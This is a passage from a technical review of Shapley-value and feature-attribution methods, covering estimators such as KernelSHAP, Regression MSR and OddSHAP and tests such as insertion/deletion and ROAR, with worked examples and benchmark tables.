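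*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) draws a random masking rate between 0 and 1 for each training example and hides each feature with that probability, which makes all subset sizes equally likely. It also adds examples with all features hidden and examples with none hidden. The paper uses this scheme, with the input format of INVASE's predictor, to train models that accept missing features from the start. Such a model needs no surrogate, but it can't be used to explain a different model already in use.

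The fourth option is a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, which makes predictions for a new table without further training. Olsen and Christensen tried it both as a replacement for the separate models and as a single surrogate. In simulations with eight features and known Shapley values, it was the most accurate of the regression methods in both roles. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did even better, but the simulated data were normally distributed, and these methods did much worse on data that were not.

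For real data, the correct game is unknown, so Olsen and Christensen measured the squared difference between the original prediction $f(x)$ and the estimate for each subset. For any estimate $\hat{v}$ of the true conditional average $v$, this splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - \hat{v}(S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v(S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(v(S) - \hat{v}(S))^2\bigr]$$

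Only the last part depends on the method, so a lower total means a more accurate game. Because the other part never disappears, a small percentage drop in the total can reflect a larger gain in accuracy.

Using TabPFN separately for each subset gave the best results on three of five datasets. On one version of a dataset about abalone (sea snails), it improved on the previous best total by 3.3% and cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, though it ran on a graphics processor instead of an ordinary one. On the other two datasets, the models being explained were tree ensembles, whose outputs change in jumps, and tree-based regressions were more accurate. On the larger of these two, a table of adults' incomes with 14 features, TabPFN took three days, while the tree-based method took 35 days.

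Giving TabPFN the full table once and marking features as missing afterwards was among the weakest methods. Olsen and Christensen suspect this is because TabPFN's training data contained few tables with whole columns missing. Accuracy improved a lot when the table that TabPFN learns from included examples with the same features missing, and improved further with a separate table for each subset size.

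### An imperfect surrogate changes the game

When a surrogate supplies the values of the game, its errors become part of the game. If it returns $\hat{v}(S) = v(S) + e(S)$, then by linearity

$$\phi_i(\hat{v}) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(e).$$

Take the earlier model that returns feature 1 and ignores feature 2, with features that match 90% of the time. At the input (1, 1), the conditional game is worth 0.9 when only feature 2 is known. Suppose an undertrained surrogate has learned only part of the link between the features and returns 0.7 instead. With the other three values correct, the scores are

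$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.7) = 0.4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.1.$$

The exact conditional scores are 0.3 and 0.2, and the marginal ones are 0.5 and 0. The surrogate's scores, 0.4 and 0.1, fall in between, but a user would still call them conditional SHAP. All three pairs add up to 0.5, so checking the total would not reveal the error. More sampling would not reveal it either, because it only brings an estimate closer to 0.4 and 0.1. A proxy fitted to sampled values of a game can also be inaccurate, but in that case the game itself stays the same, and one can check the proxy against it.

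## Estimating the same values: Shapley Net Effects, SPVIM and KernelSHAP

An exact Shapley value depends on a feature's marginal contribution to every subset, so computing it without a shortcut requires all $2^d$ values of the game. For 30 features, that is about a billion values. Shortcuts exist for linear models and decision trees. TreeSHAP is one for trees, and its two modes differ in what they compute as well as in speed. For most other models, software estimates the scores from a sample of the subsets, so two programs that make the same design choices can still return different numbers.

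### From every subset to a sample

Shapley Net Effects trains a separate linear model for every subset, which is practical only with few features and models that are quick to fit.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, proposed SPVIM, the Shapley population variable importance measure, which trains models on only some of the subsets:

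1. Draw subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to KernelSHAP's weights, and always include the empty and full sets.
2. Train a model on each distinct subset and measure its accuracy on data held back from training.
3. Fit an additive function to these accuracies by least squares, forcing it to match the accuracy with no features and with all of them. Its coefficients are the scores.

One study applied SPVIM to 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features to find out which measurements help predict death in hospital. Training models for 119 of the roughly 137 billion feature subsets took two hours. The most important feature was a summary of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, but the confidence intervals were wide.

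These intervals reflect two kinds of error. With $n$ patients and $\gamma$ sampled subsets per patient, the variance of a score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(A + \frac{B}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $A$ comes from having a limited number of patients and $B$ from having a limited number of subsets. If $A$ and $B$ are equal, going from one subset per patient to ten cuts the variance by 45%. Sampling every subset would cut it by only another 5% of the original, because the rest comes from the patients. Shapley Net Effects, which uses every subset, still has the error from $A$.

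Williamson and Feng ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. The two SPVIM rankings had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP values and 0.39 for LIME. SPVIM estimates the same values in both analyses, but SHAP describes the trained models, which may use the features differently. SHAP's lower correlation therefore does not mean that it is a noisier estimator.

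### Sampling orderings

The simplest estimator averages each feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of orderings instead of all $d!$ of them. This estimate is unbiased for any number of sampled orderings, but it can be very noisy.

In the any-of-three model, one random ordering gives a score of 1 to whichever feature comes first and 0 to the other two. After $n$ orderings, a feature's score is the share of orderings in which it came first. The exact score is 1/3, and the standard error is

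$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{n}}$$

which is about 0.047 for 100 orderings. Two runs with no mistakes in them could easily look like this:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Run B | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Feature 1 ranks first in one run and last in the other. The difference between two features' scores has a standard error of about 0.08, so a gap of less than about 0.16 is not evidence that one feature matters more. With 10,000 orderings, the standard error of each score falls to 0.0047, but two runs would still disagree about the top feature about two-thirds of the time, because the features are equally important and their ranking is random.

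Following each ordering with its reverse reduces the noise in the estimates. If feature 1 comes first in an ordering, the last feature comes first in the reverse, so the pair splits the credit between the two features. With fifty orderings and their reverses, the standard error is 0.033 instead of 0.047.

Sampling orderings is unnecessary for a model this small, since its eight subsets give the exact answer. With 100 features, sampling is unavoidable, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving it takes four times as many model runs.

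### Fitting an additive model

KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted additive model to the results. If it used every subset, the model's coefficients would be the Shapley values. Each evaluation helps determine all the scores, whereas a step in an ordering gives the marginal contribution of a single feature. If the game is additive, the fit is exact once the sample contains enough different subsets to determine the coefficients. Otherwise, the error depends on how far the game is from additive.

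Leverage SHAP, from 2025, solves the same regression but draws every subset size equally often, whereas KernelSHAP's weights favour very small and very large subsets. Drawing sizes equally matches the subsets' leverage scores, which measure how much a single data point can influence a regression.

Both methods work better if they evaluate each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Any game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a subset is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. The odd part is

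$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(S) - v(D \setminus S)\bigr]$$

and the Shapley values depend on this part alone. In the any-of-three model, it is −1/2 with no features, +1/2 with all three, and 0 for the six subsets in between. A feature therefore adds 1/2 if it joins first, 1/2 if it joins last and nothing if it joins second, which averages to the familiar 1/3.

When a sample consists of complementary pairs, the regression fits the game's even and odd parts separately, so the even part can't affect the scores. With enough pairs, KernelSHAP is exact for any game whose interactions involve at most two features. Two complementary subsets are less informative about the odd part than two unrelated ones, but pairing still gave lower errors than unpaired sampling on every dataset in the comparison.

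### Richer proxies and the bias they bring

If an additive model fits the game badly, a more flexible proxy may fit it better. A proxy $g$ predicts the value of the game from a list of which features are present. Its own Shapley values must be quick to compute.

Boosted trees meet this requirement, but using their Shapley values as the answer introduces a bias that more sampling may not remove. For example, an additive proxy fitted with equal weights to the any-of-three model is $g(S) = 0.5 + 0.25\,|S|$, as an earlier section showed, which gives each feature 0.25 instead of 1/3. This fit already uses all eight values, so there is nothing left to sample, and repeated runs would give the same wrong number.

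KernelSHAP's fit is also additive and describes the game no better, but its weights ensure that the part of the game it misses has Shapley values of zero. An ordinary tree proxy does not guarantee this.

Regression MSR, which Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) introduced in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, corrects the proxy by estimating the Shapley values of what it missed:

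$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(g) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S}\frac{a_i(S)}{q(S)}\bigl[v(S) - g(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over the $m$ sampled subsets. $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$, and $a_i(S)$ is the coefficient of $v(S)$ in feature $i$'s Shapley formula, positive if $S$ contains $i$ and negative if it does not.

For the additive proxy above, the missed amount $v(S) - g(S)$ is −0.5 with no features, 0.25 with one, 0 with two and −0.25 with three. A feature changes it by 0.75 if it joins first and by −0.25 if it joins second or third, so the average change is (0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25)/3 = 1/12. Adding this to the feature's value under the proxy, 1/4, gives its Shapley value, 1/3.

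Without a proxy ($g = 0$), the formula is an older estimator, maximum sample reuse (MSR). MSR's noise depends on the size of the game's values, so adding 100 to every value can make its estimates far noisier, even though the Shapley values don't change. With a good proxy, the noise depends only on the proxy's errors.

An estimator is consistent if it reaches the exact values once it has evaluated every subset. It is unbiased if its average over many runs is exact at any budget. KernelSHAP is consistent but slightly biased at small budgets. Regression MSR is also consistent, but it is unbiased only if the correction uses subsets that the proxy was not trained on. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts, train the proxy trees on nine, correct them with the tenth, and rotate. If the trees are corrected on their own training subsets, the correction misses part of their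 error because they were fitted to those subsets, and the typical error is 1.8 times as large.

Two other methods extend the regression. PolySHAP adds terms for groups of features and divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. It keeps KernelSHAP's weights and is consistent, but 101 features have 166,650 groups of three, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of terms. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues built on the odd part, limits the number of terms. It trains boosted trees on the sampled pairs, uses them to find the strongest odd interactions, and adds only those to the regression. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it instead returns the trees' own Shapley values uncorrected.

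### Choosing the next subset

All of these estimators fix how they sample before evaluating any subsets. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each subset using the previous results. Its proxy is a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of each untested subset and the uncertainty of that prediction. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the subset expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values, then updates the proxy. The proxy matches every value observed so far, so it is exact once all subsets have been evaluated, and it needs no correction.

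The extra computation can take much longer than running the model. On a crime dataset with 101 features, ShaplEIG's extra computation took about 18 hours for 2,048 evaluations. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cut this to less than a minute, with about the same error, by modelling only the odd part, evaluating subsets in pairs and refitting the proxy less often.

### Errors at equal budgets

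Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight games for which they could compute exact Shapley values. Each estimator had roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the games, in units of $10^{-5}$, and the average rank over all eight. Errors are comparable only within a column.

| Estimator | Film reviews (14 features) | Images (16) | Cancer (30) | Health survey (79) | Average rank |
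|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 | 5.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 | 3.3 |
| PolySHAP, groups of up to three | 8.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | not run | 3.3 |
| Tree proxy, uncorrected | 36 | 4.6 | 42 | 70 | 5.0 |
| Regression MSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 | 2.6 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 | 1.5 |

Regression MSR uses the same kind of trees as the uncorrected tree proxy and adds only a correction. The correction lowered the error in all four games, by a factor of twelve for the film reviews but only a little for the cancer data. On the cancer data, the simpler Leverage SHAP was about nine times as accurate as Regression MSR, because a flexible proxy is an advantage only if there are enough subsets to fit it to.

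In Witter and colleagues' own tests on eight datasets, with 40 evaluations per feature, the typical error as a percentage of the overall size of the scores was about 3.8% for random orderings, 3.0% for KernelSHAP, 2.1% for Leverage SHAP and 1.2% for Regression MSR with trees.

The most recent benchmark, ShapleyOG's, covers 15 games with 13 to 111 features, budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and 30 random seeds for each game. ShapleyOG had the lowest overall error at every budget, with an average rank between 1.3 and 1.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. It sometimes needed half as many evaluations as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy. Other estimators did better on a few games with at most 20 features.

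Whether OddSHAP or ShapleyOG does better depends on how long one evaluation takes. At a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner, because most of ShapleyOG's running time goes to choosing subsets. At a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time. Regression MSR, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG each did best overall in the paper that introduced it, and the three papers share authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

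### Learned explainers

All the estimators so far start again for each new input. FastSHAP, which Chen and colleagues list among the estimators that work for any model, trains a neural network to output the scores directly. Training minimises KernelSHAP's weighted squared error, averaged over many inputs and random subsets. After that, explaining an input takes one pass through the network, as with the selectors L2X and REAL-X.

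This adds an error that depends on how well the network has learned. Suppose the network returns 0.40, 0.34 and 0.29 for the any-of-three model. These add up to 1.03, so FastSHAP can subtract 0.01 from each to restore the correct total, which gives 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28. These are the same scores as in Run A above, but for a different reason. Running the network again gives identical numbers, so the error does not look like noise. Only more training or a better network can reduce it, and evaluating more subsets for this input has no effect.

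Regression MSR's correction could help here too, because it is unbiased for any proxy fixed in advance, including an additive function whose coefficients are the network's scores. The user would then have to run the model on some subsets again, which would lose some of the speed.

### How far repeated runs differ

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much KernelSHAP's explanations vary for a fixed model and input. They ran it five times per input, drawing 100 new background rows each time to fill in the removed features. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers and ten features, the top feature differed between two runs for the same person in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

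Subset sampling is unlikely to have caused the credit result, because ten features have 1,024 subsets and the budget was 1,024. The background data changed between runs, which changed the game itself. Each run can be exact for its own 100 rows and still be a noisy estimate of marginal SHAP for the whole dataset. The scores usually changed very little, but features with nearly equal scores swapped ranks.

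Explanations can agree across runs and still be far from the scores computed with the full background data. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with cluster averages, the explanations became much more stable, but on the credit data they were three to eight times further from those scores than explanations based on random rows.

A user can check for these problems separately:

1. Keep the model, input and background data fixed, and repeat the calculation with several random seeds. The spread of the scores shows the sampling noise.
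2. Use four times as many evaluations. The spread should fall by about half. If the average score also moves, the estimator was biased at the smaller budget.
3. Merge the features into ten or twelve groups, so that every subset is affordable, and compare the estimate with the exact values. This can expose a bias that the other two checks miss.
4. Redraw the background data, or use more of it, to see how much the game itself depends on those rows.

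The small problem in step 3 should use the same model as the real problem. One estimator in Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. It was more accurate than OddSHAP on the cancer data, where the model was a tree ensemble. But on the film reviews, where the model was a neural network, its error was more than twice that of random orderings.

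## An experiment with eighty methods, and how scores favour some of them

Because the design choices combine freely, one can build methods that nobody has proposed and compare them with familiar ones. Covert and colleagues did this in the paper that set out the three choices. They tried 80 methods, 68 of them new, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Behaviour explained | Removal rules | Summaries | Methods |
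|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | predicted probability of an income above $50,000 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | error on one image | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Breast cancer genes | error over the dataset | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The five shared removal rules were default values, uniform removal, the product of marginals, marginal removal and a surrogate model. The census records have only 12 features, so Covert and colleagues could also train a separate model for each of the 4,096 subsets. The summaries were remove-one, include-one, mean-when-included, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. Each dataset had its own behaviour, so the experiment compares removal rules and summaries but not behaviours.

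### Which changes moved the census scores most

Covert and colleagues used all 30 methods to explain the predictions for 256 people, then measured the average Euclidean distance between explanations from methods that differed in a single design choice.

The mean-when-included summary was far from all the others. Much of that distance probably arises because it adds the same term to every feature's score. If the average output over all subsets were 0.2, this term would contribute about 0.2 × √12 ≈ 0.69 to the distance without changing the order of the features. Shapley values were close to Banzhaf values, and about as close to the remove-one and include-one scores.

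Default values and uniform removal gave very different scores from the other removal rules. Marginal removal and the product of marginals gave nearly the same scores, so either the census features are only weakly related or the model makes little use of the relationships between them.

The separate models served as the reference for conditional removal because nobody knows the true conditional distributions. The surrogate came closest to these models on average, but it also produced more outliers, including a few badly wrong explanations. If someone wants marginal scores, closeness to the separate models is not a reason to choose a method.

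### Choosing genes

The cancer data covered 510 patients, whose tumours fall into several molecular subtypes. To avoid overfitting, Covert and colleagues picked 100 genes at random and trained a regularised logistic regression to predict the subtype. Most of the 25 methods ranked the same gene, ESR1, first.

To compare the rest of each ranking, they trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to the top 20, and averaged the errors. The surrogate with Shapley values, which is roughly SAGE, did best overall, and mean-when-included did about as well. Uniform removal did badly, and so did include-one, possibly because it ignores interactions between genes.

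This test suits a laboratory that wants to measure fewer genes. It also works like removal with separate models, which favours methods that approximate conditional removal.

### Insertion and deletion scores

The digits brought out the problem more clearly. Covert and colleagues scored those explanations with insertion and deletion, two measures that use only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features, and let $v$ be a game built from the model's output. Then

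$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(T_k), \qquad \text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(D \setminus T_k).$$

Insertion starts with every feature hidden and reveals them from the top of the ranking down, while deletion starts with the full input and hides them in the same order. A good ranking makes the model's output rise early under insertion and fall early under deletion, so in most papers high insertion scores and low deletion scores are better. Covert and colleagues tracked the model's error instead of its output, so in their experiment low insertion scores and high deletion scores are better.

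Computing $v$ requires a removal rule, which whoever runs the test has to choose. According to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), the usual practice, which goes back to the RISE paper, is to set pixels to zero for deletion and to start from a blurred image for insertion. RISE also sets pixels to zero when it computes its own scores.

### One set of rankings, three tests

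Covert and colleagues ranked the pixels of 100 digits with each of their 25 methods. They then scored the same rankings three times, changing only how the test handled the hidden pixels. The results for two of the methods, both with Shapley values, were:

| Hidden pixels in the test | Deletion, default values | Deletion, surrogate | Insertion, default values | Insertion, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
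| set to zero | 10.286 | 4.443 | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| handled by the surrogate | 0.466 | 3.151 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| handled by a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.690 | 3.728 | 0.054 | 0.015 |

Higher deletion scores and lower insertion scores are better here. The default-value explanation scores better than the surrogate explanation when the test fills in zeros, and worse when the test uses the surrogate. The third test uses a model that neither explanation uses, but it also favours the surrogate explanation, because a model trained with missing pixels approximates conditional removal too. This test measures how much information the chosen pixels carry about the digit, which may differ from how the original classifier uses them.

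The reversal follows from how the scores are defined. An insertion or deletion curve lists the values of one game as features are added or removed in one order. An explanation computed from that same game is based on the same kind of values that are used to score it.

One of the digits was a 4, which the empty gap at its top distinguishes from a 9. The gap is black, like the default value, so the default-value explanation gives it no credit, but the surrogate explanation ranks it highly. Setting the gap's pixels to zero changes nothing, so under that test the surrogate explanation gains nothing from its first steps. If the test instead hides those pixels from the surrogate, the evidence against a 9 disappears and the error rises.

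Among the summaries, Shapley values did best overall in the first two tests. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the curves, which include subsets of every size, as the Shapley value does. Include-one had a slightly lower insertion score in the third test (0.011 against 0.015 for the surrogate), which is expected when a few pixels are enough to reduce the error.

Estimation also affected the results. If every subset is equally likely, exact mean-when-included scores and exact Banzhaf values rank features identically, so their deletion scores should match. With default values and zero filling, the deletion scores were 9.508 for mean when included and 5.636 for Banzhaf values. The difference must come from how Covert and colleagues drew the subsets or from errors in the estimates.

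### The same dependence in a linear model

Two features are enough to reproduce the reversal. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5), where the output is 8, and compare the two possible rankings. Higher insertion and lower deletion are better again:

| Hidden features become | Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | feature 2 first | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | feature 1 first | 5.5 | 2.5 |
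| (0, 4) | feature 2 first | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| (0, 4) | feature 1 first | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The best ranking for a linear model sorts the features by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $x'_i$ is the value the test fills in. These products are the baseline Shapley values for the test's own baseline. A method that uses another baseline can score worse even if it makes no errors.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a version of this result. With zero filling, Occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input all give the optimal ranking for a linear model. They also conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each hidden feature.

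The second proof has a sign error. Added noise raises the output when the weight is positive, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest deletion score, and the plain gradient gives the worst ranking. Subtracting the noise would make the statement correct. The main point still holds, because the best ranking depends on $w_i x_i$ under zero filling and on $w_i$ alone under noise.

### Looking for a neutral filling

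Picard and colleagues then scored 14,000 explanations of a standard image classifier under 11 fillings, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of attribution methods by deletion score changed greatly with the filling, while the ranking by insertion score looked much steadier.

They found a troubling reason for that steadiness. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filling, and 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from any training image, as measured in the network's internal representation. A method can therefore score well on insertion by quickly making a strange image look familiar. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. On a transformer, a different type of network, insertion rankings were also less steady. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other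 researchers had proposed as a fix, did not remove the dependence.

A good filling should remove information without producing strange images, but among those tested, fillings that did better at one did worse at the other. Many were also not neutral, since the classifier often confidently predicted a class for an image that consisted only of filling.

Filling the hidden area with realistic generated content creates a different problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A generative model will fill the hidden background with more snow, so hiding the background doesn't remove the evidence.

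Picard and colleagues instead compute a filling for each network by searching for an image that makes all the activations in the second-to-last layer zero, so that only the constant terms of the last layer determine the output. This image removed more information than the ordinary fillings while staying closer to the training data. The search may not find the best image, and this better trade-off does not show that rankings become stable. By the argument about linear models, a test that uses this image would also favour attributions computed with the same image as their baseline.

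Transformers also allow attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the network's computation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares masking with black, white and minimum-intensity fillings.

### Training an explainer to win

Møller and colleagues treated the scores as valid measures of quality and trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce rankings with high insertion and low deletion scores. They compared it with eight other methods on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images. Ra-NEM had the highest average difference between insertion and deletion scores, 0.494, compared with 0.455 for the next-best method. It came first on three classifiers and fifth on the other, VGG16, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE.

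They also found some evidence that rankings can survive a change of filling. On one classifier, the differences between insertion and deletion were:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every column, although the gap between RISE and Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.128 under noise to 0.038 under blur. Ra-NEM's lead is less informative because it was trained with the same three kinds of filling. The comparison covers three methods and three fillings, which makes it much smaller than Picard and colleagues' comparison. It suggests that a large gap is more likely than a small one to persist when the filling changes.

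Some tests are even easier to pass. Sarpong and Commey mention one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in output. Any method with the summing property passes it automatically.

With language models, the amount removed can also differ between methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual tests can unfairly penalise a method because of how its scores are distributed, and corrects for the information each method is expected to lose.

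### Retraining the model

If a model performs badly on half-black images, one remedy is to let it get used to them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in all of them.
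3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

Lower accuracy in the retrained model means that the method found more useful information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that this model is not the one the method explained. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) leave ROAR out of their benchmark because a retrained model can use parts of the image that the original ignored. They think ROAR assesses attributions of the data rather than of the model.

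Under ROAR, many popular methods did no better than picking pixels at random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to negative scores. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of trucks and 100 of cars, and a chrome grille is visible in 80 of the trucks and 40 of the cars. The grille is evidence for a truck, so it scores positive in the truck photographs and negative in the car photographs. ROAR removes the highest scores, which deletes the grille from the trucks and leaves it on the cars. A retrained model can now recognise 40 cars with certainty by their grilles, so the test has made the task easier even though the attributions were right.

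The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, much as the selector's choice of pixels does in L2X. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes an earlier remedy, ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy interpolation so that a model cannot easily detect which pixels are missing.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them. They also replace full retraining with a short adjustment of the original model. The fastest version adjusts only the last layer, which is about 100 times as fast and keeps the adjusted model closer to the one being explained.

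When ROAR removed 90% of the pixels from images in three small datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored below a random ranking. Integrated Gradients ranked first in every test that kept the top pixels, but on a larger transformer its curves were almost the same as those of a random ranking.

Cai and colleagues expected, for theoretical reasons, that Integrated Gradients would score best, and they count its success in the small tests as evidence that the tests work. That reasoning is partly circular because their test fills removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad have no baseline.

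They suggest that the failure on the transformer may come from long stretches of the path where the gradient is uninformative, or from interactions that cancel. As an example of cancelling interactions, they give the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, and they blame the straight path. But the output is 0 at both ends, so any method that satisfies completeness and treats the two features alike, such as baseline Shapley values, must also give both features zero.

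### Tests with known answers

A test does not have to remove anything if the right attribution is known in advance. The hand-built networks of Lee and colleagues allow this. Their results, as mean squared errors from the answer key, include:

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
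| Shapley values from sampled orderings | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |

All four methods solve the weighted sum. The best method varies across the other three networks, partly because of the answer keys. Exact Shapley values count as partly wrong under the key for conflicting features, as the first section showed, and also under the key for interacting features. In the network with interacting features, the weight of $x$ depends on a second feature $c$. If the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$, and both features are 1, the key gives $x$ a score of 3 and $c$ a score of 0, while the exact Shapley values are 2 and 1.

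KernelSHAP's errors have a different cause. It estimates the same Shapley values as the method in the second row, so the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 probably comes from estimation error, which a larger sample should reduce. Lee and colleagues instead suggest that KernelSHAP struggles because it fits a linear model to a non-linear one.

These tests are well suited to finding such faults. One exposed a mistake in Captum, a widely used software package, whose version of DeepLIFT applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to zero on a network where some features cannot affect the prediction.

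Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to reply with one fixed token whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt. They measured the trigger's attribution relative to the positive attributions of the other words. On the version of the model that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time scored 1.000, sampled Shapley values 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. This test is ideal for removing one word at a time because a single word controls the whole reply. The any-of-three model is one of the worst cases for that method.

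Other tests keep all or nearly all of the input. Gevaert and colleagues describe one that pastes a patch onto an image to change the classifier's prediction, then checks whether the highest-scoring pixels cover the patch. This test covers only one unusual kind of evidence. Another adds slight noise to the input and measures how much the attributions change, so a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score.

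Lee and colleagues do not claim a definitive ranking, and they accept that success on hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. Comparing a method's output with a known answer can reveal that a program is broken or that the method overlooks a certain kind of effect, but it does not show how often real models contain that effect.

### What a ranking can support

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets and found that different measures seem to capture different properties. Results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. A better deletion score for method A than for method B therefore shows only that, for this model, these images and this filling, hiding pixels in A's order lowered the output faster than hiding them in B's order. The score depends only on the order of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten would not change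 it, and it cannot show whether a feature's attribution should be 0.3 or 0.2.

A removal-based score that compares marginal and conditional SHAP mostly reflects which of the two is closer to the test's own removal rule. A ranking can be more informative when it compares two estimators of the same Shapley values, because their distance from the exact values has a clear meaning.

Sometimes the application determines that rule. If broken sensors in a factory report zero, an engineer who wants to know which failures would most change the model's output should fill in zeros, even if the resulting inputs are unusual. A hospital that plans to stop taking certain measurements will train a new model without them, so its test should also use a model retrained without them. The two tests may rank the same methods differently, and each ranking would be right for the decision it was made for.

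## How often methods in common use disagree, and how to handle it

Many data scientists run several attribution methods on the same prediction and have to decide which result to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree.

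Of the 25 people, 24 said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They instead compare which features rank highest (21 people), the signs of the scores (19), the order of the top features (18) and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16).

### Six measures of agreement

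Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare only the top $k$ features of each explanation, ranked by absolute value. Take four features with scores of (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0) in explanation A and (0.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.1) in explanation B, and let $k = 2$:

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top $k$ features that A and B have in common | 1/2 |
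| Rank agreement | share in common and at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share in common and with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | share in common, at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two full rankings | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that A and B put in the same order | 4/6 |

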